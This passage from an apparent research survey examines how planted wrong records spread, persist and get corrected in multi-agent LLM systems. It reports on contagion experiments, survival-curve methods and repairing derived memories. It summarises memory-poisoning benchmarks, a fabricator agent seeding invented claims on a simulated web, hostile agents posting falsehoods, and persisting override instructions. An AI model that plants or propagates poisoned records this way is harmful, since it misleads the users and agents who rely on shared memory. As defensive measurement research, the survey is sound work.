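Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. As evidence, they report that 1.0 polluted rounds had accumulated before an intervention at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. This shows that waiting leaves more to clean up, but not that a late correction is less likely to work, because the measure stops at the intervention. To test that, an experimenter would have to make the same correction at different steps and count the wrong records that remain.

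### More links or more exposure

Comparisons between frameworks can't isolate the effect of structure, because the frameworks also differ in their prompts and rules. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) used the same six grok-4.3 agents and changed only the links between them. The agents answered invented questions with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and one agent started with the false answer. The others saw that answer as a colleague's report with a stated reliability of 0.80.

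| Links per agent | Neighbours who adopted the error at once | Share of exposed neighbours who adopted | Share of other agents who ever adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 (mesh) | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The first two measures are averages over 36 questions and the last is an average over 12. Extra links exposed more agents to the false answer but did not make any single exposure more persuasive. A third of the exposed agents adopted it each time.

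The spread levels off at 33% because of the experiment's design. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so only the two agents whose private sources were rated below 0.80 could ever adopt the error. With four links per agent, the error had already reached both of them. The experiment confirms how links create exposure and measures how well a model follows a displayed rule, but it does not measure how easily agents believe each other's mistakes.

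Niu and colleagues also show mathematically that the effect of extra links depends on whether they add communication or divide a fixed amount among more readers. Suppose one exposure in three leads to adoption. An agent that shows its error once to each reader will mislead 0.67 readers on average if it has two readers and 1.67 if it has five. If it can make only two exposures in total, it will mislead 0.67 on average, however many readers share them. The first case usually describes a shared table better, since a row stays just as visible to the analyst when the writer reads it too. The second may better describe a large store from which each agent retrieves only a few entries.

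An error often dies out by chance even when each agent that adopts it leads, on average, more than one other agent to adopt it. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with 30 links each, where each adopter led to an average of 1.2 new adopters. The error reached seven or more agents in only 19.6% of the 500 runs.

Removing links also reduces the correct information that agents receive. In a worked example with 32 agents who are each right 65% of the time, an agent has to hear from 16 others before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If one exposure in three leads to adoption and each link carries an average of 0.12 exposures, errors start to multiply at 25 links per agent, so 16 to 24 links allow 90% accuracy without errors multiplying. If two exposures in three lead to adoption, errors start to multiply at 12.5 links, and no number of links meets both conditions. The calculation assumes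 that agents make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they all run on the same model.

### Combining the responses of individual agents

Yu and colleagues call their model REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. It builds on their paired runs with and without a disturbance, in which a language model scores from 0 to 1 how far each agent's input and output differ. From many such pairs they estimate:

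1. how much of the original error, and of the errors in earlier agents' outputs, ends up in an agent's input;
2. how much of the error in its input ends up in its output.

To predict the result of a new run, they measure only the original error and then work through the agents in order, using each predicted output as part of the next agent's input. REPA does this for four kinds of error at once and lets one kind turn into another. With a single kind of error and inputs that simply add up, the calculation for one agent is:

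`output error = response × (original error, if exposed + errors from earlier agents)`

Take a chain of three agents that each pass on half of the error they receive, and an original error of 0.8:

| Agent | Only the first agent sees the original error | All three see it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 in, 0.4 out | 0.8 in, 0.4 out |
| Second | 0.4 in, 0.2 out | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 in, 0.6 out |
| Third | 0.2 in, 0.1 out | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 in, 0.7 out |

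The final error is 0.7 when all three agents see the original, seven times as large as when only the first agent does. The third agent's own exposure contributes 0.4 of this, the second agent's 0.2 and the first agent's 0.1. The agents are equally cautious in both cases, but when all three see the original, the last agent receives the error again at full strength after the other two have weakened it.

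The sums 1.2 and 1.4 are above the top of the scale, so they could not occur as measurements. If inputs are capped at 1, the final error is 0.5, which is still five times 0.1.

REPA adds up the contributions along every path from the original error to the final answer, so it works for chains. It handles feedback loops by treating each repeated turn of an agent as a separate step.

### One exposed agent or all of them

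Yu and colleagues tested this contrast on HotpotQA questions, using three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a mesh, a debate and a vote. Under common exposure, they put the error into the task input that the agents share. Under single-agent exposure, they put it into only one agent's input.

Averaged over the six workflows, common exposure lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while exposing one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Accuracy was lower under common exposure in every combination of model and workflow, but the size of the drop also varied with the communication structure. With Qwen2.5-14B, for example, common exposure lowered accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the workflow with feedback.

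An experimenter can plant a wrong record in a shared table with a single edit, as with one exposed agent, but every agent that reads the row sees the error directly, as under common exposure. In the supplier run, the writer would have seen the wrong delivery time even if the analyst had left it out of the cost figure. An experiment that corrupts one agent's input may therefore greatly understate the harm from a corrupted record that many agents read.

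The figures don't apply directly to a shared table, though. The agents in these experiments received the shared task input at the start, whereas agents may read a table at different times, and one may correct it before the next reads it. Also, no agent in the experiments had a clean version of the input, but in the supplier run the offer still shows 12 days, and an agent that opens it can object.

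### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues ranked their test conditions by how strongly the final output reacted to the error, and compared this ranking with REPA's predictions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models. For the best simple regression from the original error to the final one, it was between 0.36 and 0.58. REPA may have done better partly because it took into account which agents were exposed, which makes a large difference by itself, whereas the regression pooled common and single exposure.

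REPA predicted the size of the reaction much less accurately. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. In a wider test on ten subjects, the rank correlation for questions about photosynthesis was 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. The model is therefore more useful for deciding which arrangement is riskier than for forecasting how wrong an answer will be.

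The judge that scored these runs also received a description of the injected error and an instruction not to treat it as evidence. The judge audit described earlier used a different procedure, and Yu and colleagues note that it does not validate the older scores.

A related calculation helps locate the source of a fault. It subtracts the deterioration inherited from earlier agents from each agent's total and selects the agent with the most left over. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, this method identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most.

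### Errors that shrink along a chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors that arose without injection. The study ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on general subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support.

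In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Matching the claims in each answer with those in the next gave these results:

| What happened at a handover | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Error kept | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
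| Correct claim damaged or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement came from deleting claims, and the later answers also lost correct content. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

The order of the models accounts for part of the fall. The average score of all first answers equals GPT-5.3's overall average, and the average of all third answers equals LLaMA-3-70B's. GPT-5.3 therefore seems always to have written first and LLaMA-3-70B always third, so the main runs can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. In a further comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3's answers scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it wrote last, compared with 0.418 when it wrote first. Revising earlier answers thus seems to reduce errors, but by less than the main result suggests.

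This agrees with REPA's description of chains where each agent passes on only part of an error, but contrasts with Xie and colleagues' chains, where 89% to 100% of agents adopted the planted notice. A likely reason is that agents can check claims about DNA against much of what they learned in training, but can't check whether a fictional data source has moved. A supplier's delivery time is more like the data source. Jamshidi and colleagues also list runs with injected errors among their experiments but report no separate results for them.

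### What an extra link carries

The studies largely agree that more links make an error spread faster. Xie and colleagues saw this in their frameworks. Yu, Wang and colleagues also found in their false-belief experiments that structure affected the speed of spread, though changing the structure offered little protection. The studies disagree about whether extra links make the final result worse.

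Zhou and colleagues found that adding one link between agents greatly improved task completion when faults were injected. In their sequential workflow, a worker's evidence passes through a verifier to the agent that makes the decision. Their flat workflow adds a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent. The flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential one. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat workflow rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5%.

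The benefit depended on where the fault occurred. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence on its way to the verifier, the direct link still carried an intact copy, and the success rate was 42 percentage points higher than in the sequential workflow. When they corrupted information before the two routes divided, both routes carried the same error and the difference was less than one percentage point. In a smaller test, the flat workflow succeeded in all 18 runs when one route stayed clean and in none of 18 when the fault reached every route.

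Extra links between agents can also hide faults. About half of the failures that remained in the flat workflow showed no sign of a problem when the fault occurred, compared with 19% in the sequential workflow.

Loops can prolong an error or help correct it, because they send information back to earlier agents. In the contagion model, they return an error to agents that had recovered from it. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a loop returned flawed answers for revision, and the closed-loop design withstood faults that ruined a linear one.

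In the supplier run, the writer reads both the delivery row and the analyst's cost figure. Both are based on the wrong figure of 21 days, so they aren't independent, and comparing them doesn't expose the error. A link to the supplier's offer would give the writer the correct figure. An experiment that compares communication structures should therefore record, for each agent, how many routes lead back to the planted record and whether any lead to evidence the experimenter didn't alter.

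## Measuring how long a wrong record lasts

The harm a wrong record does depends on how long it stays wrong and how many agents read it. If the checker had corrected the delivery row at step 5, before the analyst read it, the cost figure and the report would both have been right. An error's duration can be measured in several ways even for a single run, because agents may adopt a record, notice the mistake, correct the record and repair the work based on it at four different times.

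### Four clocks for one run

Each clock starts at step 3, when the experimenter changes the row.

| Clock | Stops when | Supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first adoption | An agent asserts the record or relies on it | Step 6, after 3 steps |
| Detection latency | An agent or monitor flags the record as wrong | Step 9, after 6 steps |
| Lifetime of the planted record | Someone corrects or removes the record | Step 10, after 7 steps |
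| Lifetime including derived records | Nothing derived from the record is still wrong | Not by step 14, so at least 11 steps |

The last duration is a lower bound, because the analyst's cost figure was still wrong when the run ended.

The gaps between the clocks show where the team lost time. Three steps passed between the first adoption of the error and its detection, and the writer produced the wrong draft in that time. The checker corrected the row one step after detecting the error, so a faster correction would have saved at most one step.

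A study also has to define the event that ends each interval it measures. Detection latency can end the first time anyone flags the error, but an error can become harder to see later. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 hallucinations through a four-stage pipeline and tested at each stage whether they were detectable. At the last stage, 81 of them were no longer detectable. Their detection latency would be short by that measure, but someone who checked only the final text would have missed them.

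A wrong record should be counted as corrected only when the stored record changes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examined personal assistants that agree with a user's mistake and save it to memory. With one assistant, Hermes-Agent, retracting the mistake in conversation lowered the failure rate on later related tasks only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while editing the memory lowered it to 30.3%.

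The fourth clock is necessary because, as *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found, conclusions based on a wrong fact can still cause errors after someone corrects the fact. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, offers a way to see this in a log. It sorts the later sessions in which an agent retrieves the planted falsehood by whether the agent retrieves only the original entry, only entries derived from it, or both. We can sort single reads in the supplier run the same way. The reads at steps 4, 6 and 9 retrieve only the original row, and the writer's read at step 7 retrieves both the row and the cost figure. Any read of the cost figure after step 10 would retrieve only a derived record.

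### Records still wrong when the run ends

Suppose a researcher plants one wrong record in each of ten runs and observes each run for ten more steps. The agents correct five of the records, after 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8 steps. The other five are still wrong after 10 steps.

The five corrected records lasted 4.2 steps on average. This figure is misleading because it leaves out the records that lasted longest. A worse team that corrected only one record, after 2 steps, would average 2 steps and look better.

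Statisticians call the other five lifetimes censored, meaning that the researcher knows only that they exceed ten steps. A survival curve uses both kinds of lifetime by giving the share of records that are still wrong at each point:

| Steps after planting | Still wrong just before | Corrected | Share still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
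| 8 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |

Half the records survive to the end. To summarise the curve in one number, the researcher can calculate the area under it up to a chosen limit, which is called the restricted mean:

`2 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 7.1 steps`

On average, then, a record was wrong for 7.1 of the ten steps. If the researcher had watched for 20 steps and the agents had corrected no more records, the restricted mean would have been 12.1. Restricted means from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same limit.

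In practice, runs often end at different times. The Kaplan-Meier method handles this by multiplying the shares that survive each correction time, counting only the records still under observation:

`share still wrong = ∏ (1 − records corrected / records still wrong and observed)`

Suppose one of the five uncorrected records was in a run that ended after step 4. Six records would then still be under observation at step 5 and five at step 8, so the final share would be 0.7 × 5/6 × 4/5, or about 47%. Dropping the short run would give 44%, and assuming its record stayed wrong until step 10 would give 50%.

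The method assumes that a run's length is unrelated to how hard its record is to correct. That is doubtful for agents, which often stop when they believe they have finished. A team that rarely checks its work may stop early, and its wrong records would then drop out of the calculation when they would have raised the curve. It is safer to give every run the same number of steps, or to let the agents continue with further work on the same store after they deliver their result.

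The curve also shows whether corrections become rarer with time. At each step, the researcher can divide the number of records corrected by the number still wrong just before. This proportion, called the hazard, is similar to the recovery rate δ in the contagion model of Xie and colleagues, but δ applies to agents and stays the same in every round.

### Lifetimes and snapshots in published experiments

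Researchers have applied survival analysis to LLM agents, but rarely to wrong records. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) draws Kaplan-Meier curves, treats agents still active at step 20 as censored and reports restricted means. However, it measures the time until an agent decides to make a claim, which ends the episode, rather than the time until an error is corrected.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports how long errors last, though the agents made these errors themselves. In tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, the agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) before the end of the observed run. Across a broader set of tasks, the median recovery took two steps for every model.

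Those two steps describe only the errors from which an agent recovered. Agents recovered from 659 of the 1,202 OSWorld errors. Half of all the errors is 601, which is 91% of those recoveries, so the time by which agents had recovered from half of all errors must be near the slow end of the observed recovery times, well above their median.

*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, shows how much failed attempts can raise the number of agent calls per recovery. On tasks with a known fix, runs in which the agent had a plan to help it took a median of 7 to 12 calls. The researchers also divided the calls in all attempts by the number of complete recoveries, which gave 21 calls per recovery with GPT-6.1-sol and 415 with Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's figure was so high because most of its runs never completed.

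Other experiments record only whether an error is present at a fixed time. In *MemDoctor*, 80% of distorted memory entries and 65% of omissions were still there at the end of the dialogue. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence against poisoned memory, defines its persistence rate as the share of planted items that are still active after a dormant period. Each of these figures gives only one point on a survival curve. The 80% figure, for example, would be the same whether the memory corrected the other fifth of its distorted entries at once or took the whole dialogue to do so.

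Measuring errors every round is better but may still not show how long a wrong record lasts. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the hallucination score rose from 0.089 in round 1 to 0.164 in round 5 when the experimenters corrupted the agent that acts as judge. A score like this combines all the errors present in a round. If it stays level, the same errors may have lasted throughout, or the agents may have corrected some and made new ones. To tell which happened, researchers have to give each wrong record an identifier and track it separately.

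### A false claim after its promoter leaves

The false-belief study by Yu and colleagues tests whether a group of agents still believes a falsehood once nobody promotes it any more. It draws on the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

The researchers invented 540 claims, each stating that something nonexistent belongs to a real or invented group. One claim is that in 2022 Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. The claims cover eight subject areas and four levels of plausibility, from ordinary news to the impossible. One agent, the fabricator, promotes the claim to five honest agents, who have no instruction to favour it. The agents share a simulated web, which at first contains only genuine background pages. In each round, an honest agent:

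1. searches the web for the claim and reads excerpts from the three best matches;
2. considers them together with its neighbours' messages and its own private memory, then accepts the claim, rejects it or declares itself uncertain;
3. rewrites its memory;
4. publishes an article supporting the claim if it has accepted it.

The honest agents' articles are derived records, and other agents may mistake them for independent evidence. In one run with GPT-5.5, an agent's first search for the Rowan returned the fabricator's article and two pages about other Xiaomi bands. The agent answered "uncertain" because it had no independent evidence. In the next round, the search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the fabricator and two by honest agents who had accepted the claim. A neighbour also sent the agent a message supporting the claim. The agent then accepted it and published its own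 article.

Yu and colleagues report reach, the share of honest agents that accept a claim, and the share of claims that all five accept. After ten rounds, reach averaged over three communication structures was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5, 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims and still accepted 82.4% of the impossible ones.

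Their measure of speed is the round in which an agent settled, meaning the last round, from round 2 onward, in which it switched to accepting the claim. An agent that accepts in round 2, has doubts in round 3 and accepts again in round 4 gets a value of 4. Agents that accepted in round 1 and never wavered have no value, and neither do agents that never accepted. With the Qwen models, the last agent to settle did so after 3.73 rounds on average in groups made up of two communities, and after 5.07 when every agent heard every other. These averages leave out claims on which no agent switched after round 1.

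To test persistence, the researchers silenced the fabricator from round 5 onwards but left its articles on the web and the honest agents' memories intact. They ran this test with two models in which every agent heard every other:

| Model | Plausibility of the claim | Accepted in round 5 | Round 10, fabricator gone | Round 10, fabricator still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | High | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
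| Qwen3-8B | Moderate | 95.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Low | 74.1% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Impossible | 71.4% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate | 73.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low | 50.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Impossible | 56.9% | 56.9% | 57.9% |

By round 5, the fabricated claim could persist without the fabricator. Acceptance of the claim changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points after the fabricator stopped promoting it, and keeping the fabricator active for the remaining rounds would have added at most 2.6 points.

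The result is strong evidence of persistence over five rounds, but these are averages at two points in time. An average can stay level while some agents drop the claim and others adopt it, so the table doesn't show how long any one agent believed it. Both models are also small and accepted most claims. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 accepted far fewer while the fabricator was active, but the study doesn't test those two models after it leaves.

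The claims probably persisted more because of the articles than because of the memories. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, agents that could only search the web accepted 85.0% of claims, agents that could only talk to each other accepted 27.5%, and agents with only their private memory accepted 6.6%. The fabricator kept publishing throughout that test, so the results don't directly explain what happened after the withdrawal. Deleting the articles at round 5 in some runs and the memories in others would show which contributed more.

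### Correcting the claim

The researchers then tried to reduce acceptance, again using Qwen3-8B and silencing the fabricator at round 5. They applied two precautions from the start and two corrections after round 5. The table shows acceptance in round 10:

| Measure | Honest agents that accept | Claims that all five accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
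| "Official source" label on the genuine pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refutation article on the web | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Broadcast correction to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The label had little effect, presumably because the genuine pages never mention the invented thing and so can't contradict the claim. The refutation article addressed the claim directly, but an agent would see it only if it ranked among the top three search results, and many articles supporting the claim competed for those places. The platform's broadcast told every honest agent that a review had found the claim false. Its advantage could have come from its authority or from reaching every honest agent, and the comparison can't separate the two.

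As the second column shows, most of the acceptance that remained with refutation articles came from groups in which all five agents still believed the claim, whereas most of what remained after the broadcast came from groups whose agents disagreed with each other. The broadcast thus often ended the consensus without convincing every agent.

Neither correction removed the false articles. If an experimenter counted the error as over only when every wrong record was gone, its lifetime would be censored in all these runs, even those where all five agents had come to reject the claim. A study should therefore measure how long the agents believe the claim separately from how long the wrong records stay in memory.

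### Facts, preferences and personas

How long an error lasts may also depend on what it is about. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) studied content that keeps influencing agents after the event that introduced it. In one example, an agent registers a tool called `normalize_data` with a preference for dates written year first. A second agent later calls `normalize_data` expecting the month first but gets the year first, and the log records only a successful call.

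To measure persistence, Wang introduced four kinds of content at turn 0, continued the conversation on other topics and checked at intervals whether the model's answers still reflected the content. The kinds were false facts, such as the Eiffel Tower standing in Lyon, preferences, such as always recommending Python, personas, such as speaking like a pirate, and instructions that override the model's normal rules. The table shows in how many trials the model followed the content at the start and at the end:

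| Content | Llama-3.1-8B, turns 0 and 10 | Qwen2.5-coder 3B and 7B (same result for each), turns 0 and 20 | GPT-4o-mini, turns 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0 of 10, then 0 | 0 of 5, then 5 | 0 of 5, then 0 |
| Preference | 10 of 10, then 10 | 5 of 5, then 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 |
| Persona | 9 of 10, then 1 | 5 of 5, then 0 | 3 of 5, then 5 |
| Instruction | 10 of 10, then 10 | 0 of 5, then 0 | 0 of 5, then 5 |

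Only the result for preferences was the same for every model. Personas faded in three of the four models, and both Qwen models adopted the false facts and kept them. These findings contradict the simpler rule in an earlier abstract of *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, that false facts that conflict with a model's training self-correct while preferences, personas and instructions persist without decay.

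Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini rejected the false fact from turn 0, so it is also misleading to say that they "correct themselves". They most likely rejected it because they had learned the right answer in training. They would not resist a false delivery time in this way, because training would not have taught them the right one.

The preference result measures how long a model keeps following a preference, so it doesn't give the lifetime of an error either. Nothing in these trials corrects or removes the preference, and a model that goes on recommending Python is following what looks like a standing request. It would be more informative to change the preference halfway through and count the turns until the model followed the new one.

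Wang does not fit half-lives to the 20-turn curves. All five trials agreed in almost every cell, so the curves jump between none and all instead of declining gradually. With five trials per cell, even a unanimous result is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training knowledge gives some protection against wrong records. The agent in the study writes its conclusions to a store from which it later retrieves records. When all the retrieved records were false, the probability that the agent copied the falsehood was 0.711 for the facts its model had learned least well and 0.411 for those it had learned best.

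In Wang's tests, some errors appeared late. In three of the twelve combinations of model and content tested over 20 turns, none of the five trials showed the error at turn 0, but all did by turn 20. Similarly, when Wang introduced the content only to the planner in a pipeline of four GPT-4o-mini agents, the planner's output reflected it in 40 of 100 runs and the last agent's output in 75. A study that ends once the first reader has ignored the wrong record would miss such cases, so the time to first adoption can be censored too.

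### Errors that return after a correction

A correction may not last, so it does not necessarily end a wrong record's lifetime. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent that rewrites its whole memory after each action, using the previous version and the latest observation. At one point the memory placed the agent in the bathroom and listed a metal pot as holding an unknown substance. The observation showed the agent in the kitchen and the pot empty. The next version of the memory corrected the room but kept the wrong claim about the pot.

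Later, the memory put the agent in the wrong room again, although it had not moved. The claim about the pot stayed wrong through several updates despite repeated observations of an empty pot. It then became too vague to judge and finally disappeared. Choi and colleagues distinguish three outcomes here:

- **Persistence:** a wrong claim continues from one update to the next.
- **Recurrence:** a claim becomes wrong again after a correct version.
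- **Omission:** a wrong claim disappears without a correct one replacing it.

This is a single run that the researchers selected afterwards, so it shows that relapses can happen but not how often. In *SecondChance*, agents that had fixed an error with the help of a plan later undid the fix in 13 of 84 runs on BFCL (a set of tool-calling tasks), 4 of 58 on the benchmark τ² and 1 of 26 on AppWorld. When the test software supplied the corrected state instead, agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

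A single lifetime is ambiguous when a corrected record becomes wrong again. Suppose a record is wrong for 4 steps after it is planted, right for the next 2, and wrong again for the last 4. Its time to first correction is 4 steps, but it is wrong for 8 of the 10 steps and still wrong at the end. A study can report all three facts. If it reports only the time to first correction, a team of agents that keeps reintroducing an error looks as good as one that corrects it permanently after the same number of steps.

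Omission needs its own category. If an agent deletes the delivery row, no agent can copy the wrong number from it any more, but the analyst also has no delivery time to work with. Counting deletion as correction would favour teams that delete everything they doubt.

### Timing a live memory service

The examples so far count steps, rounds or turns. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured time in seconds on a working service. They built MemClaw, a commercial store where groups of agents share records, and ArgusFleet, a test program that writes and reads records as those agents would.

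One test timed how soon a new fact became visible to other agents in the same group. The program wrote eight facts one at a time and searched for each as soon as the service confirmed the write, repeating the search every quarter of a second if necessary. Every fact appeared in the first search, after a median of 0.83 seconds and at most 1.97 seconds, which is about how long any search takes. The delay occurred before the confirmation, because the service processes each record first. In a busier test, the median write took 1.8 seconds, but one write in a hundred took more than 19 seconds.

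In an earlier version of the test, the measured delay was tens of seconds. That version wrote all the facts first and then worked through a queue of searches, so most facts were visible long before the program looked for them. The measured delay therefore grew with the number of searches in the queue.

The same mistake is easy to make with a planted record. If the log shows that the row was wrong when the writer read it at step 7 and right when the planner read it at step 13, the correction happened between those steps. Taking step 13 as the time of correction would overstate the error's lifetime. The researcher should log every change to the row or report the interval.

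Another test checked whether the service marks a fact as outdated when a newer one contradicts it. The program made 200 pairs of writes, each pair giving two different values for the same property of the same thing. In 90 pairs the service accepted both writes, and in all 90 it marked the older record as outdated within about six seconds. The service looks for contradictions only after it confirms a write, so the program had to fetch the records again to see the mark. A first attempt looked for the mark in the confirmations and found it in none of the 200 pairs.

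However, the service rejected 206 of the 400 writes before it could compare them. A filter blocks any new record that closely resembles an existing one, and two contradictory statements about the same thing often differ by a single word. Repetitive test data also caused some of the rejections, and Margalit and colleagues could not separate the two causes. The service retired the older record in all 90 pairs that got past the filter, but the program found a retired record in only 98 of the full 200 pairs.

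This filter could make a wrong record last forever when it would otherwise have lasted six seconds. In the supplier run, such a filter might reject the checker's correction from "delivery 21 days" to "delivery 12 days" because the two records are nearly identical. An experiment on a real store should therefore log attempted corrections as well as successful ones, so that a team that tried to fix the error can be distinguished from one that never noticed it.

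The test also measures only whether a record is replaced, not whether its replacement is correct. The service retires the older of two conflicting records, whichever is right, so a wrong new entry would displace a correct old one just as reliably. Margalit and colleagues tested their own product, but they published the event logs behind their figures and reported the product's faults, including the rejected writes.

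## Testing whether a correction reaches the copies

In the supplier run, the writer still delivered a wrong report after the checker had corrected the delivery row. To find out how much a correction fixes, a researcher has to correct the planted record at a chosen moment and then keep measuring the records and outputs that depend on it.

### Why derived records stay wrong

A store usually keeps a derived record as a separate entry, so changing the source doesn't change the derived record. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems by deleting a source, correcting it, or changing tools so that it became obsolete. Afterwards, agents could still retrieve between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items.

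Agents may keep using even the original record after it has been corrected. Many systems mark a contradicted fact as invalid but keep it as history. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five such systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. None enforced the revocation by default. The old policy ranked above the new one in searches, and agents acted on the old one.

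Copies of a false claim can also keep agents believing it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a test in Terrarium in which hostile agents posted on shared message boards that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which agents had accepted this claim and asked the agents again. The agents answered wrongly 58% of the time with the complete conversation in their input, and 2% of the time after the researchers removed the repeated false claims. Redundant copies explained most of the wrong answers, so deleting a single copy would often have changed little.

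### Correcting facts beneath a chain of conclusions

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* uses 50 simulated episodes to measure what happens after a correction. In each episode, a supply-chain assistant receives 24 facts about invented companies and ports, one per step, and six are wrong. The assistant answers yes-or-no questions from these facts and stores its conclusions. Some questions build on earlier conclusions, in chains of one to five levels. Twenty steps after a fact arrives, a program checks it and replaces it if it is wrong. At the end, the researchers ask the questions again.

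When the program corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of 462 later test questions correctly. Removing the outdated conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length raised accuracy to 99.1%, so it was the conclusion's content that lowered accuracy, not the extra text.

The researchers also varied the delay before the correction, using 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. With longer delays, more conclusions were based on the error, and the gap widened between correcting only the source and also correcting everything derived from it. At 20 steps, correcting only the source led to 0.22 more wrong answers per episode with GPT-5.6-luna and 0.14 more with DeepSeek-flash.

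A record can depend on a wrong fact and still be right. For example, a stored conclusion that the supplier's goods arrive within a month is true whether delivery takes 12 days or 21. In the episodes with DeepSeek-flash, the researchers found that the conclusion was wrong in only 682 of the 2,630 cases where it depended on a corrected fact. The figures from Zhao and colleagues include every affected item that agents can still retrieve, so they may overstate how much wrong information remains.

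A stored answer can also need repair when the correction doesn't change the right answer. One question was whether a project met at least two of four conditions. It did, but GPT-5.6-luna mistakenly stored "no". The program later corrected one of the four facts, and the right answer was still "yes", so the stored answer needed repair because of the model's earlier mistake. An experiment therefore has to compare each stored value with the truth after the correction, rather than assume that the record was right when the agent wrote it.

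### Repairing too much and too little

To repair derived records automatically, the software needs to know which entries depend on which. In these experiments, it follows the recorded links from a corrected fact, withdraws every conclusion it reaches and has the model answer again from the current facts. The researchers compared five ways of choosing the links. The table gives results for live runs with GPT-5.6-luna, in chains of one, three and five levels:

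| Inputs linked to each conclusion | Wrong conclusions reached | Wrong final answers per episode | Conclusions redone per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs that the rule uses | 100% | 0.02 | 10.8 |
| Inputs that a language model judges to support the conclusion | 97% | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| Inputs that point the same way as the conclusion | 97% | 0.05 | 5.7 |
| Inputs that could each have reversed the conclusion alone | 83% | 0.14 | 2.8 |
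| Random inputs, matched in number to the language model's choice | 64% | 0.21 | 6.6 |

Without repair, there were 0.53 wrong answers per episode. In live runs, each repair changes the memory that later steps use, so the memories of the five versions gradually diverge. The researchers therefore also replayed one set of logged conclusions with each set of links, so that only the links differed. The ranking was the same, with 98% coverage for the language model's links and 66% for the random ones.

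As the chains grew from one level to five, the share of all dependent conclusions that the language model's links covered fell from 68% to about 50%, but the links still reached at least 95% of the wrong ones. The model could leave out so many links because it nearly always recorded enough inputs to guarantee the conclusion. If a rule requires two of four conditions and three of them hold, recording any two of those three is enough, because the conclusion holds as long as those two stay true. The fourth method in the table records nothing in this case, since no single change would reverse the answer, so it misses the error if two of the three facts turn out to be wrong.

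When the researchers deleted a quarter of the links from the complete set, repairs reached only 60% of the wrong conclusions, and wrong answers rose from 0.04 to 0.43 per episode. When they instead added false links, increasing the total by half, accuracy did not fall, but the model had to redo 18.1 conclusions per episode instead of 10.0.

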